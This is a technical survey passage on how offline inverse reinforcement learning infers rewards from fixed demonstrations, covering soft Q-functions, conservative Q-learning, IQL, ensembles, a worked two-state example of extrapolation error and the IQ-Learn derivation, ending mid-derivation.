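# Q-value errors on unseen actions when rewards are inferred from fixed demonstrations

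## Rewards, Q-functions and fixed datasets

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover a reward function, a numerical description of what an agent was trying to achieve, from a record of the agent's decisions. Economists have worked on the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. In a standard example, John Rust's 1987 study of bus maintenance, the record shows when a manager replaced an engine and when he kept it running, and the economist wants to find the costs that would make those choices sensible. Machine-learning researchers more often want a reward they can use to train a robot or driving system to behave like an expert.

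Many methods infer the reward through a Q-function, which scores each action in each state by its long-run consequences. The learner fits the Q-function to explain the demonstrator's choices, then derives the reward from it. The fitted Q-function also gives values to actions the demonstrator never took, and the calculation uses these values even though the data contain no outcomes for those actions. If the learner cannot try the actions, it cannot correct errors in their values. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, where the reward is known and only the data are fixed, encountered this problem first and developed most of the remedies.

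### Decision processes and soft values

The usual model is a Markov decision process. At each step, an agent in state $s$ takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r(s,a)$, and moves to a next state $s'$ drawn from a transition distribution $P(s'\mid s,a)$. For the bus manager, the state is the engine's mileage and the actions are "keep" and "replace". A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

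Where a policy spends its time matters as much as what it does there. The occupancy measure records both:

$$d^{\pi}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\big[\,p_0(s,a) + \gamma\,p_1(s,a) + \gamma^2 p_2(s,a) + \cdots\big],$$

where $p_t(s,a)$ is the chance that an agent following $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$. A policy's occupancy measure is the discounted share of time that the policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. A dataset covers a policy well when it contains plenty of examples wherever that policy's occupancy measure is large.

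Real demonstrators do not always do the same thing in the same state, so the model has to allow for some randomness. The common device is an agent that maximises reward plus entropy, where the entropy of a policy in a state, $-\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s)$, is large when the policy spreads its choices. The soft Q-function $Q(s,a)$ is the expected discounted reward plus policy entropy from taking $a$ in $s$ and then following such an entropy-regularised policy. The soft value $V(s)$ is the log-sum-exp of the soft Q-values over all actions, and the best policy is a softmax:

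$$V(s) = \log\sum_{a}\exp Q(s,a), \qquad \pi(a\mid s) = \exp\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big).$$

The soft Bellman equation ties these quantities to the reward:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[V(s')\big].$$

If two actions have soft Q-values of 1 and 0, the soft value is about 1.31 and the agent picks the better action 73% of the time. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the same equations follow from the economists' model, in which the agent always picks the best option but a private random shock shifts the appeal of each option at each step. If the shocks are suitably scaled, no one could distinguish the two models from a record of states and actions.

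### Inferring a reward from a fixed record

Taking logarithms of the softmax policy gives

$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,b) = \log\pi(a\mid s) - \log\pi(b\mid s),$$

so the frequency with which an expert prefers $a$ to $b$ in a state reveals the difference between their soft Q-values. Rearranging the soft Bellman equation then gives the inferred reward, $r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$.

For any bounded function $\Phi$ of the state, adding $\Phi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]$ to the reward leaves the softmax policy unchanged. Demonstrations therefore determine the reward only up to such a term, unless the analyst adds an assumption, as economists do when they set the reward of one "anchor" action to zero in every state.

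A fixed dataset adds to these problems, which exist even with unlimited data. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's transitions from those generated by the current policy, and it rewards the policy for transitions that resemble the expert's. This requires an environment in which to run the policy. In offline reward learning, the learner has only a list of triples $(s,a,s')$, without rewards, and cannot collect more. It must therefore estimate both the transition distribution and the expert's policy from that list. An action that never appears in a state has an observed frequency of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity. A neural network instead assigns the action a finite log-probability, which depends on the network's architecture, its starting weights and any nearby data.

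Q-value extrapolation error is the error of a learned Q-function at state-action pairs that the data do not cover. It causes a corresponding error in the inferred reward, called reward extrapolation error, because the reward formula contains both $Q(s,a)$ and $V(s')$.

A practitioner who only wants a policy could skip the reward altogether. Behaviour cloning fits a policy to the demonstrated actions by supervised learning, without estimating the value of any action. Its weakness is that errors compound. Suppose a cloned policy leaves the expert's path with probability 1% at each step and never returns, because no demonstration shows how. Over 100 steps, it will spend about 37 off the path on average. If it recovered immediately after every slip, the average would be 1. In general, for a fixed error rate per step, the loss can grow with the square of the episode's length. A reward might help,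 since a policy trained on it can learn to return to good states, but the reward has to be roughly right in states the expert never visited.

### Expert data, diverse data and D4RL

Expert data are demonstrations by the agent whose reward the learner tries to infer. They tend to be narrow. For example, a competent driver rarely drives on the hard shoulder, so the demonstrations contain very few examples of what happens there. Diverse data are extra transitions of mixed or lower quality that widen coverage. A transition from a poor action helps in estimating the dynamics because it shows what follows from that action, but it is not evidence that the expert would have wanted it.

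Most experiments in the field take both kinds of data from *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), which released standard datasets, typically of a million steps, for MuJoCo and other tasks. MuJoCo is a physics simulator for jointed bodies. In its stock tasks, a learner must make a simple figure move forward: Hopper has one leg, while HalfCheetah and Walker2d have two. The actions are continuous joint torques, so almost every possible action is strictly unseen, and it matters more whether the data contain a nearby one. The "random" sets come from an untrained policy, and the "medium" sets come from a half-competent policy whose training was stopped partway. "Medium-replay" holds all the experience the learner gathered in reaching that level, and "medium-expert" mixes expert and poorer data in equal parts. The benchmark keeps a simulator for each task because, as Fu and colleagues argue,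 estimating a policy's quality from logged data alone is not yet reliable enough.

D4RL was built for algorithms that are given the reward. Researchers studying offline reward learning use its datasets but withhold the recorded rewards from the algorithm, and they use the simulator's reward only to score the final policy. D4RL is still in use, and *Minari* (2026), a public library of reinforcement learning data, hosts 31 D4RL datasets and 26 other MuJoCo datasets among its 338.

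### Extrapolation error when the reward is known

In ordinary offline reinforcement learning, each record includes the reward, and the goal is to learn a policy better than the one that collected the data. The standard method, Q-learning, repeatedly moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the target $r(s,a) + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$. The reward and the next state come from the dataset, but the maximum is over every action available in $s'$, including actions the dataset never pairs with that state. Because the learner uses its own estimates in the targets, which is called bootstrapping, an error in one estimate spreads to others.

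Errors on unseen actions can inflate the Q-learning target even when they average zero. Suppose a state has ten actions all worth exactly 0, and the network's estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The average estimate is still about 0, but the largest of the ten averages about 1.5, and the target uses the largest. The excess then spreads to earlier states. If every update adds an excess of 1, the total approaches $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. The log-sum-exp in the soft Bellman equation doesn't prevent this, because it is never below the maximum. In the example with soft Q-values of 1 and 0, adding an unseen third action that the network estimates at 5 raises the soft value from 1.31 to 5.02.

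A learner that can act will correct this overestimation by trying the overrated action, receiving less reward than predicted and lowering its estimate. Overestimation can even encourage exploration. A learner with only fixed data cannot test the action, so it never makes this correction. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, called the problem extrapolation error and showed that it was severe on the Hopper task. They trained agents with DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, on three kinds of fixed data. The first agent learned from a million steps of deliberately noisy, varied behaviour. The second learned from the same experience as another DDPG agent, while that agent was collecting it. The third learned from a million transitions from a trained expert. All three did much worse than the agents that had supplied their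 data, and their value estimates were unstable or diverged.

The shared-stream case is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm and data, but only one could act on its own mistakes. The expert case is the most relevant to demonstrations. The agent soon began choosing actions the expert never took, because its value estimates for them were optimistic, and it failed to learn. D4RL scores, where 0 is roughly a random policy and 100 an expert, show the same pattern. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) reproduces the benchmark's figures for the three MuJoCo expert datasets. Soft actor-critic, an online algorithm run without any offline safeguard, scored between −1.9 and 0.7, while behaviour cloning scored between 107.0 and 125.7.

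Kumar and colleagues note that the training update evaluates Q-values only at next states in the dataset, so the bad queries involve unseen actions in familiar states. Unfamiliar states become a problem later, when someone runs the policy.

### Conservative Q-Learning

The general cure goes by the name of pessimism, or conservatism: assign low values or rewards where the data give little support. Buckman and colleagues, in a line that *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) quotes, put it as an instruction to "Behave as though the world was plausibly worse than you observed it to be". Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, applies the idea to the Q-function through one extra term in the loss. In its best-known form the learner minimises

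$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sum_{a}\exp Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\hat\pi_\beta(\cdot\mid s)}[Q(s,a)]\Big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - y\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, $\hat\pi_\beta$ is the frequency of each action in it, $y$ is the Bellman target computed from the known reward and the previous Q-function, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the first term. That term is the conservative penalty. It lowers Q-values over all actions, pressing hardest on the highest, and raises them on actions in the data. (It is also $V(s) - Q(s,a)$ averaged over the data, which is the behaviour cloning loss for a softmax policy, a fact that becomes important with IQ-Learn.)

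The effect is easiest to see in a table with one entry per state and action. Kumar and colleagues analyse a version that replaces the log-sum-exp with the average Q-value under some chosen action distribution $\mu$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$Q(s,a) = \bar y(s,a) - \alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a\mid s)}{\hat\pi_\beta(a\mid s)} - 1\right),$$

where $\bar y$ is the average target. Let $\mu$ split evenly between two actions, one of which makes up 90% of the data in that state and the other 10%. The update lowers the rare action by $4\alpha$ and raises the common one by about $0.44\alpha$. The average under $\mu$ falls by about $1.8\alpha$, although one of the two values has gone up.

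If $\mu$ is the policy under evaluation and the penalty weight $\alpha$ is large enough, CQL's lower-bound theorem guarantees that, with high probability, the policy's expected value in each dataset state is no higher than its true value. The theorem does not bound each Q-value separately, and the values of actions common in the data may well be overestimated. Kumar and colleagues chose this deliberately, since dropping the part of the penalty that raises values would bound every Q-value, but much more loosely. On D4RL's medium dataset for Hopper, CQL underestimated its policy's value by 7.5, while the version without that part underestimated by 157.

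A lower bound can also be far from the true value. On the NeurIPS review page for *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), one referee pointed out that if rewards are positive, a Q-function equal to zero everywhere would also satisfy the theorems. The authors promised to add a guarantee about the policy itself, which partly satisfied the referee. The final version guarantees that, with high probability, the learned policy performs worse than the data-collecting policy by no more than a stated margin, which shrinks as the dataset grows.

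Another referee's objection concerns unseen actions. The formula above divides by $\hat\pi_\beta(a\mid s)$, which is zero for an action with no examples. The squared-error term then does nothing to offset the penalty, and if values are stored in a table, the action's value falls without limit. The proofs avoid this by assuming that every action has some examples in every dataset state, which fails when actions are continuous. In practice, the neural network tends to give similar actions similar values, which limits the fall, so the size of the drop at an unseen action depends as much on the network as on the theory.

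CQL worked despite this. On a Walker2d dataset that mixed random and expert behaviour, it scored 91.1, while the next best method scored 2.7. Its gain was smaller on pure expert data, and on HalfCheetah it scored slightly below behaviour cloning, 104.8 to 107.0. Kumar and colleagues prove that a strong enough penalty widens the gap in Q-value between dataset actions and other actions beyond its true size. This helps with choosing actions, which depends on ranking bad actions below good ones. It is more of a concern when inferring a reward from the Q-function, because the inferred reward depends on the size of the gap.

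### In-sample targets, critic ensembles and learned models

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, instead avoid evaluating unseen actions. Their method, implicit Q-learning (IQL), fits a separate value function to the Q-values of dataset actions only. It uses an asymmetric squared error that can weight underestimates, for example, nine times as heavily as overestimates. This pulls the fitted value towards the Q-value of the best action in the data. The fitted value then replaces the maximum in the Q-function's target.

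Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *The In-Sample Softmax for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that IQL still depends on how often each action occurs in the data, so many poor actions lower its value estimate. They instead keep the soft Bellman equation and restrict the log-sum-exp to actions that the data-collecting policy might take. Both methods keep unseen actions out of the targets, but neither gives the Q-function correct values for those actions.

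Critic ensembles penalize actions on which their Q-value estimates disagree. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, train $N$ Q-networks and take the lowest estimate, which is roughly equivalent to subtracting a multiple of the estimates' standard deviation from their mean. The networks agree on dataset actions but differ on unseen ones, so unseen actions receive a larger penalty. The multiple grows slowly with the number of networks, from about 1.6 for 10 to 3.0 for 500. Hopper's medium dataset required 500 networks before An and colleagues added a term that keeps the networks diverse. Kumar and colleagues had found that the minimum of 20 networks still overestimated the policy's value by 885,000 on the same dataset. *Q-Ensemble for Offline RL* (2022) later reduced the number of networks by training on larger batches.

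Model-based methods learn a dynamics model, which predicts the next state, and then train the policy on simulated experience. *MOPO* (2020) replaces the reward with $\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda u(s,a)$, where $u$ estimates the model's error and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $u$ bounds the model's error, the learned policy performs about as well as any policy that stays in regions of low uncertainty. In practice, $u$ is a heuristic computed from an ensemble of models, as *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) describes. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies a penalty of this type to offline training for real robots.

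*COMBO* (2021) omits the error estimate, on the ground that deep networks estimate their own uncertainty poorly. It lowers Q-values directly at simulated state-action pairs outside the data's support, much as CQL does for unseen actions. Someone still has to set the penalty's strength, and COMBO's developers had no procedure for using the data alone to choose one setting that would work across datasets.

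## A worked example of an unseen action changing the inferred reward

In ordinary reinforcement learning the reward goes in and a Q-function comes out. Reward inference runs the soft Bellman equation backwards:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\big].$$

*IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty et al., 2021) calls this the inverse soft Bellman operator and proves that, for a fixed policy, it pairs every reward with exactly one Q-function. Even a Q-function with many errors converts into a reward under which its values would be correct, so the conversion doesn't reveal the errors.

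The formula uses the Q-value of the action in question and, through $V(s')$, the Q-values of every action in the next state. Demonstrations usually contain only a few of those actions.

### Two states and three actions

The example world has two states, A and B. In A the only action is "go", which leads to B. In B the agent can "stop" or "leap", and both end the episode. The discount factor is 0.9, and the true rewards are 0 for "go", 1 for "stop" and −3 for "leap".

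Since the episode ends after B, the Q-values at B equal the rewards. The soft value of B is $\log(e^{1}+e^{-3}) \approx 1.018$, and $Q(A,\text{go})$ is 0.9 times that, about 0.916. The expert leaps on 1.8% of visits to B. There is a 40% chance of seeing no leap in 50 visits, so the action could easily be missing from the data by chance.

Suppose a network gets every Q-value right except $Q(B,\text{leap})$, which the data contain nothing about. The table shows what the formula returns for several guesses at that value.

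| Q(B, leap) | V(B) | Inferred reward of "go" | Inferred reward of "leap" | Probability of leaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1.000 | 0.016 | −10 | 0.00002 |
| −3 (true value) | 1.018 | 0 | −3 | 0.018 |
| 0 | 1.313 | −0.266 | 0 | 0.269 |
| 3 | 3.127 | −1.898 | 3 | 0.881 |

With a guess of +3, the inferred reward of "leap" is too high by 6, and the softmax policy leaps 88% of the time. The inferred reward of "go" falls by about 1.9, even though the dataset records that action accurately, because the soft value of B has risen by 2.109 and the formula subtracts 0.9 times that increase. An analyst who checked the inferred reward only on demonstrated transitions would see an unexplained penalty of about 1.9 for "go" and would not see the error for "leap".

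Even a guess of 0, roughly where a freshly initialised network starts, overrates "leap" by 3.

The low reward for "go" does no harm as long as the high value of B offsets it, because −1.898 + 0.9 × 3.127 is again 0.916. The two errors stop cancelling once something rules out the leap. Suppose a barrier blocks the leap, and A has a second action, "quit", which ends the episode with a reward of 0. Going is then worth 0.9 under the true rewards and −0.998 under the inferred ones, so the softmax policy goes 71% of the time under the true rewards but only 27% under the inferred ones. A cautious algorithm that refuses unseen actions has the same effect as the barrier. Pessimism applied only during policy training can therefore stop the agent from leaping but still leave it reluctant to go where the expert went.

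When the reward is known, the same bad guess has a different effect. The reward of "go" stays at 0, so the target for $Q(A,\text{go})$ becomes 2.814 instead of 0.916. The excess is again 1.898, but it is now in a Q-value and propagates to the Q-values of earlier actions. The Q-value of an action leading to A would be too high by 1.708, and that of the action before it by 1.537.

In the inferred-reward example, the error stops at the inferred reward for "go" because the calculation makes the simplification of holding $Q(A,\text{go})$ fixed. A real learner adjusts all its Q-values together and may split the error between them. If an economist made "go" an anchor action, with its reward fixed at 0, the whole error would appear in $Q(A,\text{go})$, as it does when rewards are known.

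The inversion itself can magnify Q-value errors only by a limited amount. Kang proves that the log-sum-exp never changes by more than the largest change among its inputs, so if every Q-value is within $\varepsilon$ of its true value, every inferred reward is within $(1+\gamma)\varepsilon$ of its true value. This guarantee is useful only where something bounds $\varepsilon$, and the data do not bound it for unseen actions.

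### A guess that is too low

In the −10 row, where the guess is pessimistic, the reward of "go" is almost right, at 0.016, but the reward of "leap" is −10, which is just the guess itself. With a guess of −100, the reward of "go" would still be 0.016 and the reward of "leap" would be −100. Two analysts who used the same demonstrations but different guesses would therefore publish different rewards for leaping, and neither would have evidence for their value.

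High and low guesses differ so much in their effect on "go" because of the slope of the soft value:

$$\frac{\partial V(B)}{\partial Q(B,\text{leap})} = \pi(\text{leap}\mid B).$$

Raising the Q-value of leaping raises $V(B)$ almost one for one when the model already gives leaping a high probability, but lowering the Q-value further barely changes $V(B)$ once that probability is very low.

But the low guess leaves the inferred reward of "go" accurate only because the expert really dislikes leaping. Suppose instead that B offers two actions, both worth 1, and the expert picks between them evenly. In three visits to B, each action has a one-in-eight chance of never appearing. Heavily penalizing the missing action would lower $V(B)$ from 1.693 to 1 and raise the inferred reward of "go" by 0.62. This mistake is easy to make with small datasets, where an action's absence is weak evidence that the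 expert avoids it.

### Which way does fitting push unseen actions?

The example has not yet explained where the +3 comes from. *BiCQL-ML* (2025) adds Conservative Q-Learning to reward inference on the grounds that existing methods often overestimate rewards for unseen actions. Whether they do depends on how they fit the Q-function, and the most common way makes overestimation less likely.

Most of these methods make the expert's actions likely under the softmax policy. For one recorded "stop" in B, the loss is $-\log\pi(\text{stop}\mid B) = V(B) - Q(B,\text{stop})$, and its gradient with respect to the Q-values is

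$$\frac{\partial}{\partial Q(B,a)}\big[V(B)-Q(B,\text{stop})\big] = \pi(a\mid B) - \mathbf{1}[a=\text{stop}].$$

For "leap", the gradient is its probability, which is positive, so gradient descent lowers its Q-value. The more overrated an action is, the more gradient descent lowers its Q-value. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) gives the same gradient for fine-tuning language models on demonstrations, where the state is the text so far and each possible next token is an action.

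Training starts from the bad guess, with "leap" at 3 and "stop" at 1, and takes steps of size 1. After two steps "leap" has fallen to 1.56 and "stop" has risen to 2.44, so the expert's action already has the higher value. After about thirty steps the gap between them passes its true size of 4, and it keeps growing because the dataset contains no leaps that would reduce it. So if the values are stored in a table, training ends up underestimating the unseen action relative to the seen one at a state where the expert acts.

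However, a neural network shares its weights across states, so an update that raises the Q-value of leaping in a state where the expert leaps can also raise it in B. The likelihood term still pushes that value down in B, so a method that contains this term has some built-in protection there. Garg and colleagues' derivation shows that IQ-Learn's offline loss contains it.

Language models are an extreme case because a demonstration contains one token at each position, out of a vocabulary of tens of thousands, so almost every action is unseen. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that supervised fine-tuning is a special case of inverse Q-learning, and they recover a reward for each token from the fine-tuned model. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes related work that treats the model's logits (its raw scores for the next token)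 as Q-values and applies the same inversion. Fitting the demonstrations lowers the Q-values of all the unseen tokens.

When the action is a token, the next state is the old text plus that token. For a robot, computing the reward of an unseen action also requires a next state that nobody recorded. Garg and colleagues say it must come from the environment or a dynamics model. The example avoided this difficulty by letting "leap" end the episode. In both settings, the formula then uses the soft value of the next state. That state may contain no expert action, in which case the likelihood loss does not apply there.

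### States where the expert never acted

Suppose the recording stops on arrival in B. The dataset still contains the transition from A to B, so the formula still uses $V(B)$, but no recorded choice in B lowers the Q-value of either action. If the network happens to assign both "stop" and "leap" a Q-value of 3, the soft value of B is 3.69 and the inferred reward of "go" is −2.41.

Cut-off recordings produce such states, and diverse data produce many more. For example, a half-trained walking policy reaches positions the expert never visited. The dataset may record what the policy did next, but that action is not evidence of what the expert would have chosen, so it does not belong in the likelihood.

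The closest experiments come from offline reinforcement learning with known rewards. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu et al., 2024) studies model-based methods that simulate only a few steps from each dataset state. Some states can appear only at the last simulated step, so the data contain them as next states but never as states to act from. Training uses these states' values in its targets but never updates them directly.

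To separate this problem from errors in the model, Sims and colleagues replaced the learned dynamics with the simulator's true dynamics. MOBILE, a leading method that penalises model uncertainty, fell from 106.6 to 17.2 on Hopper's medium dataset and from 115.2 to 7.7 on Walker2d's medium-expert dataset, although its performance should have improved. On HalfCheetah's medium dataset it lost only a couple of points. The perfect model reduced the uncertainty penalty to zero, and that penalty had been holding down values at the untrained states.

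In a more direct test on a small two-dimensional task, the agent's performance rose for about 25 passes of training. The policy then began to steer the agent toward regions with untrained values, and eventually the reward stopped affecting its behavior. Supplying the correct values at only the untrained states, which made up 0.4% of the states that came up in training, fixed the failure.

Bootstrapping causes the collapse, whereas inverting a finished Q-function uses each bad value only once, as a spurious penalty or bonus on the transition that leads to it. The policy's attraction to untrained regions is more worrying for reward inference. A new policy trained on an inferred reward will visit states that are in neither the expert data nor the diverse data. The reward there is whatever the network outputs, and maximising it will steer the policy towards states where that output is too high.

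### Continuous actions that the policy misses

With two actions, computing the soft value takes one line. With continuous actions the sum becomes an integral, $V(s) = \log\int\exp Q(s,a)\,da$. This is the logarithm of what Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, call the partition function, which they describe as often unknown and intractable to compute. Garg and colleagues therefore train an explicit policy $\pi$ alongside the Q-function and use

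$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a) - \log\pi(a\mid s)\big].$$

This quantity is never higher than the true soft value. The gap equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $\pi$ to the softmax policy implied by the Q-function. The gap is large when $\pi$ misses a region where the Q-function is high, and the fit then lowers Q-values only for the actions that $\pi$ samples.

Suppose the sampled policy in the two-state world always stops, while $Q(B,\text{leap})$ is 3. The estimate of $V(B)$ is then 1 instead of 3.127, because the samples miss the peak at "leap". The reward of "go" comes out at 0.016, exactly as it did with a heavy penalty on leaping, and the rewards on all demonstrated transitions look normal. But the reward of "leap" is still inflated at +3, and a later optimiser could find it.

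Policy training moves $\pi$ towards high Q-values, so $\pi$ will soon sample actions from a broad, nearby peak but can miss a narrow one. Many implementations use a Gaussian policy, which has a single peak and tends to settle on one good region when there are several.

Uniform sampling can in principle reach every action, but the number of samples needed grows quickly with the number of action dimensions. If a region of overrated actions spans a tenth of the range of each joint torque, it fills a tenth of the action space for one joint and a millionth for the six joints of HalfCheetah. Only about one in 4,000 batches of 256 uniform samples would then include an action from that region.

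Ta, Cousineau and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Energy-Based Models for Implicit Policies*, ran into this problem with robot policies that score actions instead of outputting one directly. Training raised the score of the demonstrated action relative to a set of sampled alternatives. In theory, the likelihood is highest when all the probability is in infinitely thin spikes on the demonstrated actions, which is the continuous version of the ever-growing gap between "stop" and "leap". On some tasks, training worked well when the alternatives were very close to the demonstrated action. Sampling this way mainly lowers the scores of actions near the demonstration and does very little to lower those of distant actions.

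### Q-values outside the range of the data

*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) examines how networks extrapolate to those distant actions when rewards are known. The paper divides unseen actions by whether they fall inside the convex hull of the dataset's actions in a state, which is the set of all weighted averages of those actions. Inside the hull, the network can interpolate between recorded actions. Outside it, networks with ReLU units, the standard piecewise-linear kind, tend to continue in a straight line, so a Q-function that is rising at the edge of the data keeps rising.

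The experiment first trained Q-functions on four D4RL datasets with offline SARSA, which computes each target using the next action in the data instead of maximising over all actions. It then trained a policy to find the action with the highest Q-value in each state, and measured that action's vector length relative to the maximum possible. Some networks used layer normalisation, which rescales the outputs of hidden layers and limits how large a Q-value can get.

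| Dataset | Highest-Q actions | Highest-Q actions, with layer normalisation | Actions in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze (ultra-diverse) | 98% | 98% | 81% |
| AntMaze (umaze-diverse) | 99% | 99% | 81% |
| Pen, a robot-hand task (cloned) | 99% | 99% | 84% |
| Hopper (medium) | 95% | 94% | 62% |

The actions with the highest Q-values were almost at the limit of what the agent could do, well beyond typical actions in the data, and layer normalisation hardly changed that. Because training used SARSA, no target took a maximum over unseen actions. Extrapolation by the network was therefore enough to raise the Q-values, and bootstrapped overestimation cannot explain the rise.

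The table shows where the Q-values are highest, not whether they are accurate. In some control tasks, full torque is the best action. The paper's toy regression has a similar limitation. Its target function grows with distance from the origin, and the network is trained on it only within a radius of 0.5. The paper counts high predictions outside that radius as overestimates, but the function keeps growing there, so a straight-line continuation would match it. For safety, the paper's standard requires Q-values outside the data to stay below the best value inside, because no network can determine the trend there. That is sensible for choosing actions, but it does not make the low values correct, and a reward computed from them would have the same defect as the −10 for leaping.

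None of these Q-functions was learned from demonstrations alone, and a likelihood term would have lowered the Q-value of any action the policy sampled. The study is therefore relevant to reward inference mainly where the policy samples few actions, which is likely in the corners of a high-dimensional action space.

Its remedy, PARS, combines layer normalisation with larger rewards so that the network distinguishes more sharply between actions inside and outside the data. It also trains Q-values towards a minimum at impossible actions, 100 to 1,000 times beyond the agent's limits, so that Q-values fall towards those actions. PARS averaged 81.6 on eight AntMaze datasets, against 60.6 for the best of ten standard offline methods and 75.3 for the best of five methods built for reaching goals. On the MuJoCo and robot-hand tasks, PARS still used an ensemble of ten Q-networks, which, according to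 the paper, helps correct errors inside the hull, particularly on those tasks.

This remedy is awkward to apply to reward inference because it relies on recorded rewards. PARS multiplies those rewards by a constant and computes its minimum Q-value as the scaled lowest reward divided by $1-\gamma$. A learner with only demonstrations has no recorded rewards to scale, and the lowest reward is part of what it is trying to infer.

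## IQ-Learn: reading a reward off one Q-function

IQ-Learn needs no recorded rewards. It trains one Q-function on demonstrations, takes the policy from the softmax of the Q-values, and computes the reward with the inverse soft Bellman formula. Garg and colleagues designed it to avoid the unstable training of adversarial methods, not to deal with unseen actions. But its offline loss is the CQL loss with every reward set to zero, so it already includes a conservative penalty.

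### From a contest to a single function

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning sets a reward against a policy. The reward should favour the expert over every alternative, and the policy should collect as much of that reward as it can while staying random:

$$\max_{r}\,\min_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{d^{E}}[r(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi}}[r(s,a)] - H(\pi) - \psi(r).$$

Here $d^{E}$ and $d^{\pi}$ are the occupancy measures of the expert and the policy, $H(\pi)$ is the policy's discounted entropy, and $\psi$ is a convex penalty on the reward. Solving this by training a new policy for every candidate reward is slow. Adversarial methods alternate between updating the reward and the policy, which is faster but often unstable.

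Garg and colleagues begin by replacing the reward with a Q-function. For a fixed policy, the inverse soft Bellman operator in matrix form is

$$r = Q - \gamma P^{\pi}(Q - \log\pi),$$

where $P^{\pi}$ averages over the next state and the policy's next action. The matrix $I - \gamma P^{\pi}$ has an inverse whenever $\gamma < 1$, which is why the learner can search over Q-functions without losing any candidate reward.

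The term $\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi}}[r] + H(\pi)$ still seems to require running the policy. But the policy's reward plus entropy at each step averages to $V^{\pi}(s) - \gamma V^{\pi}(s')$, and when these differences are added up along an episode, each value after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the value of the starting state is left:

$$\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi}}[r(s,a)] + H(\pi) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0}\big[V^{\pi}(s_0)\big].$$

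The policy now enters the objective only through $V^{\pi}$. For a given Q-function, $V^{\pi}$ is largest when $\pi$ is the softmax of the Q-values, and that is also the policy that solves the inner minimisation. Substituting it removes the policy altogether. With a penalty of the form $\psi(r) = \mathbb{E}_{d^{E}}[r - \phi(r)]$ for some concave function $\phi$, the problem becomes

$$\max_{Q}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{d^{E}}\Big[\phi\big(Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]\big)\Big] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0}\big[V(s_0)\big].$$

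The soft value $V$ is a log-sum-exp, which is convex in the Q-values, and it appears in the objective only with minus signs. If $\phi$ never decreases, the objective is concave in $Q$, so gradient ascent on a table of Q-values cannot get stuck at a local maximum that isn't global. This guarantee does not hold for a neural network, because the objective is not concave in the network's weights.

### The chi-squared penalty

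The function $\phi$ determines how the method measures the distance between the expert's behaviour and the policy's. The most common choice is $\phi(x) = x - x^2/4\alpha$, which corresponds to a chi-squared divergence and amounts to penalising squared rewards, more heavily when $\alpha$ is smaller.

This $\phi$ does decrease once $x$ exceeds $2\alpha$, which breaks the simple concavity argument. Garg and colleagues repair it by showing that the best reward for any policy never gets that high. Setting the derivative to zero gives that reward explicitly:

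$$r(s,a) = 2\alpha\left(1 - \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{E}(s,a)}\right).$$

The formula bounds the reward from above but not from below. A state-action pair that the policy visits eleven times as often as the expert does gets a reward of $-20\alpha$, and the reward decreases without limit as the expert's share of the visits approaches zero. The penalty averages squared rewards over expert data only, so it does not limit how low the reward can go for an action the expert never takes.

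### The offline loss

The starting-state term can be estimated from demonstrations, but Garg and colleagues found that the Q-function then overfits. Their offline version uses the cancellation of values a second time. It holds for the occupancy measure of any policy, including the expert's, so

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0}[V(s_0)] = \mathbb{E}_{d^{E}}\big[V(s) - \gamma V(s')\big].$$

Substituting this into the chi-squared objective cancels $\gamma V(s')$ outside the square. Written as a loss to minimise, the result is the paper's Equation 12:

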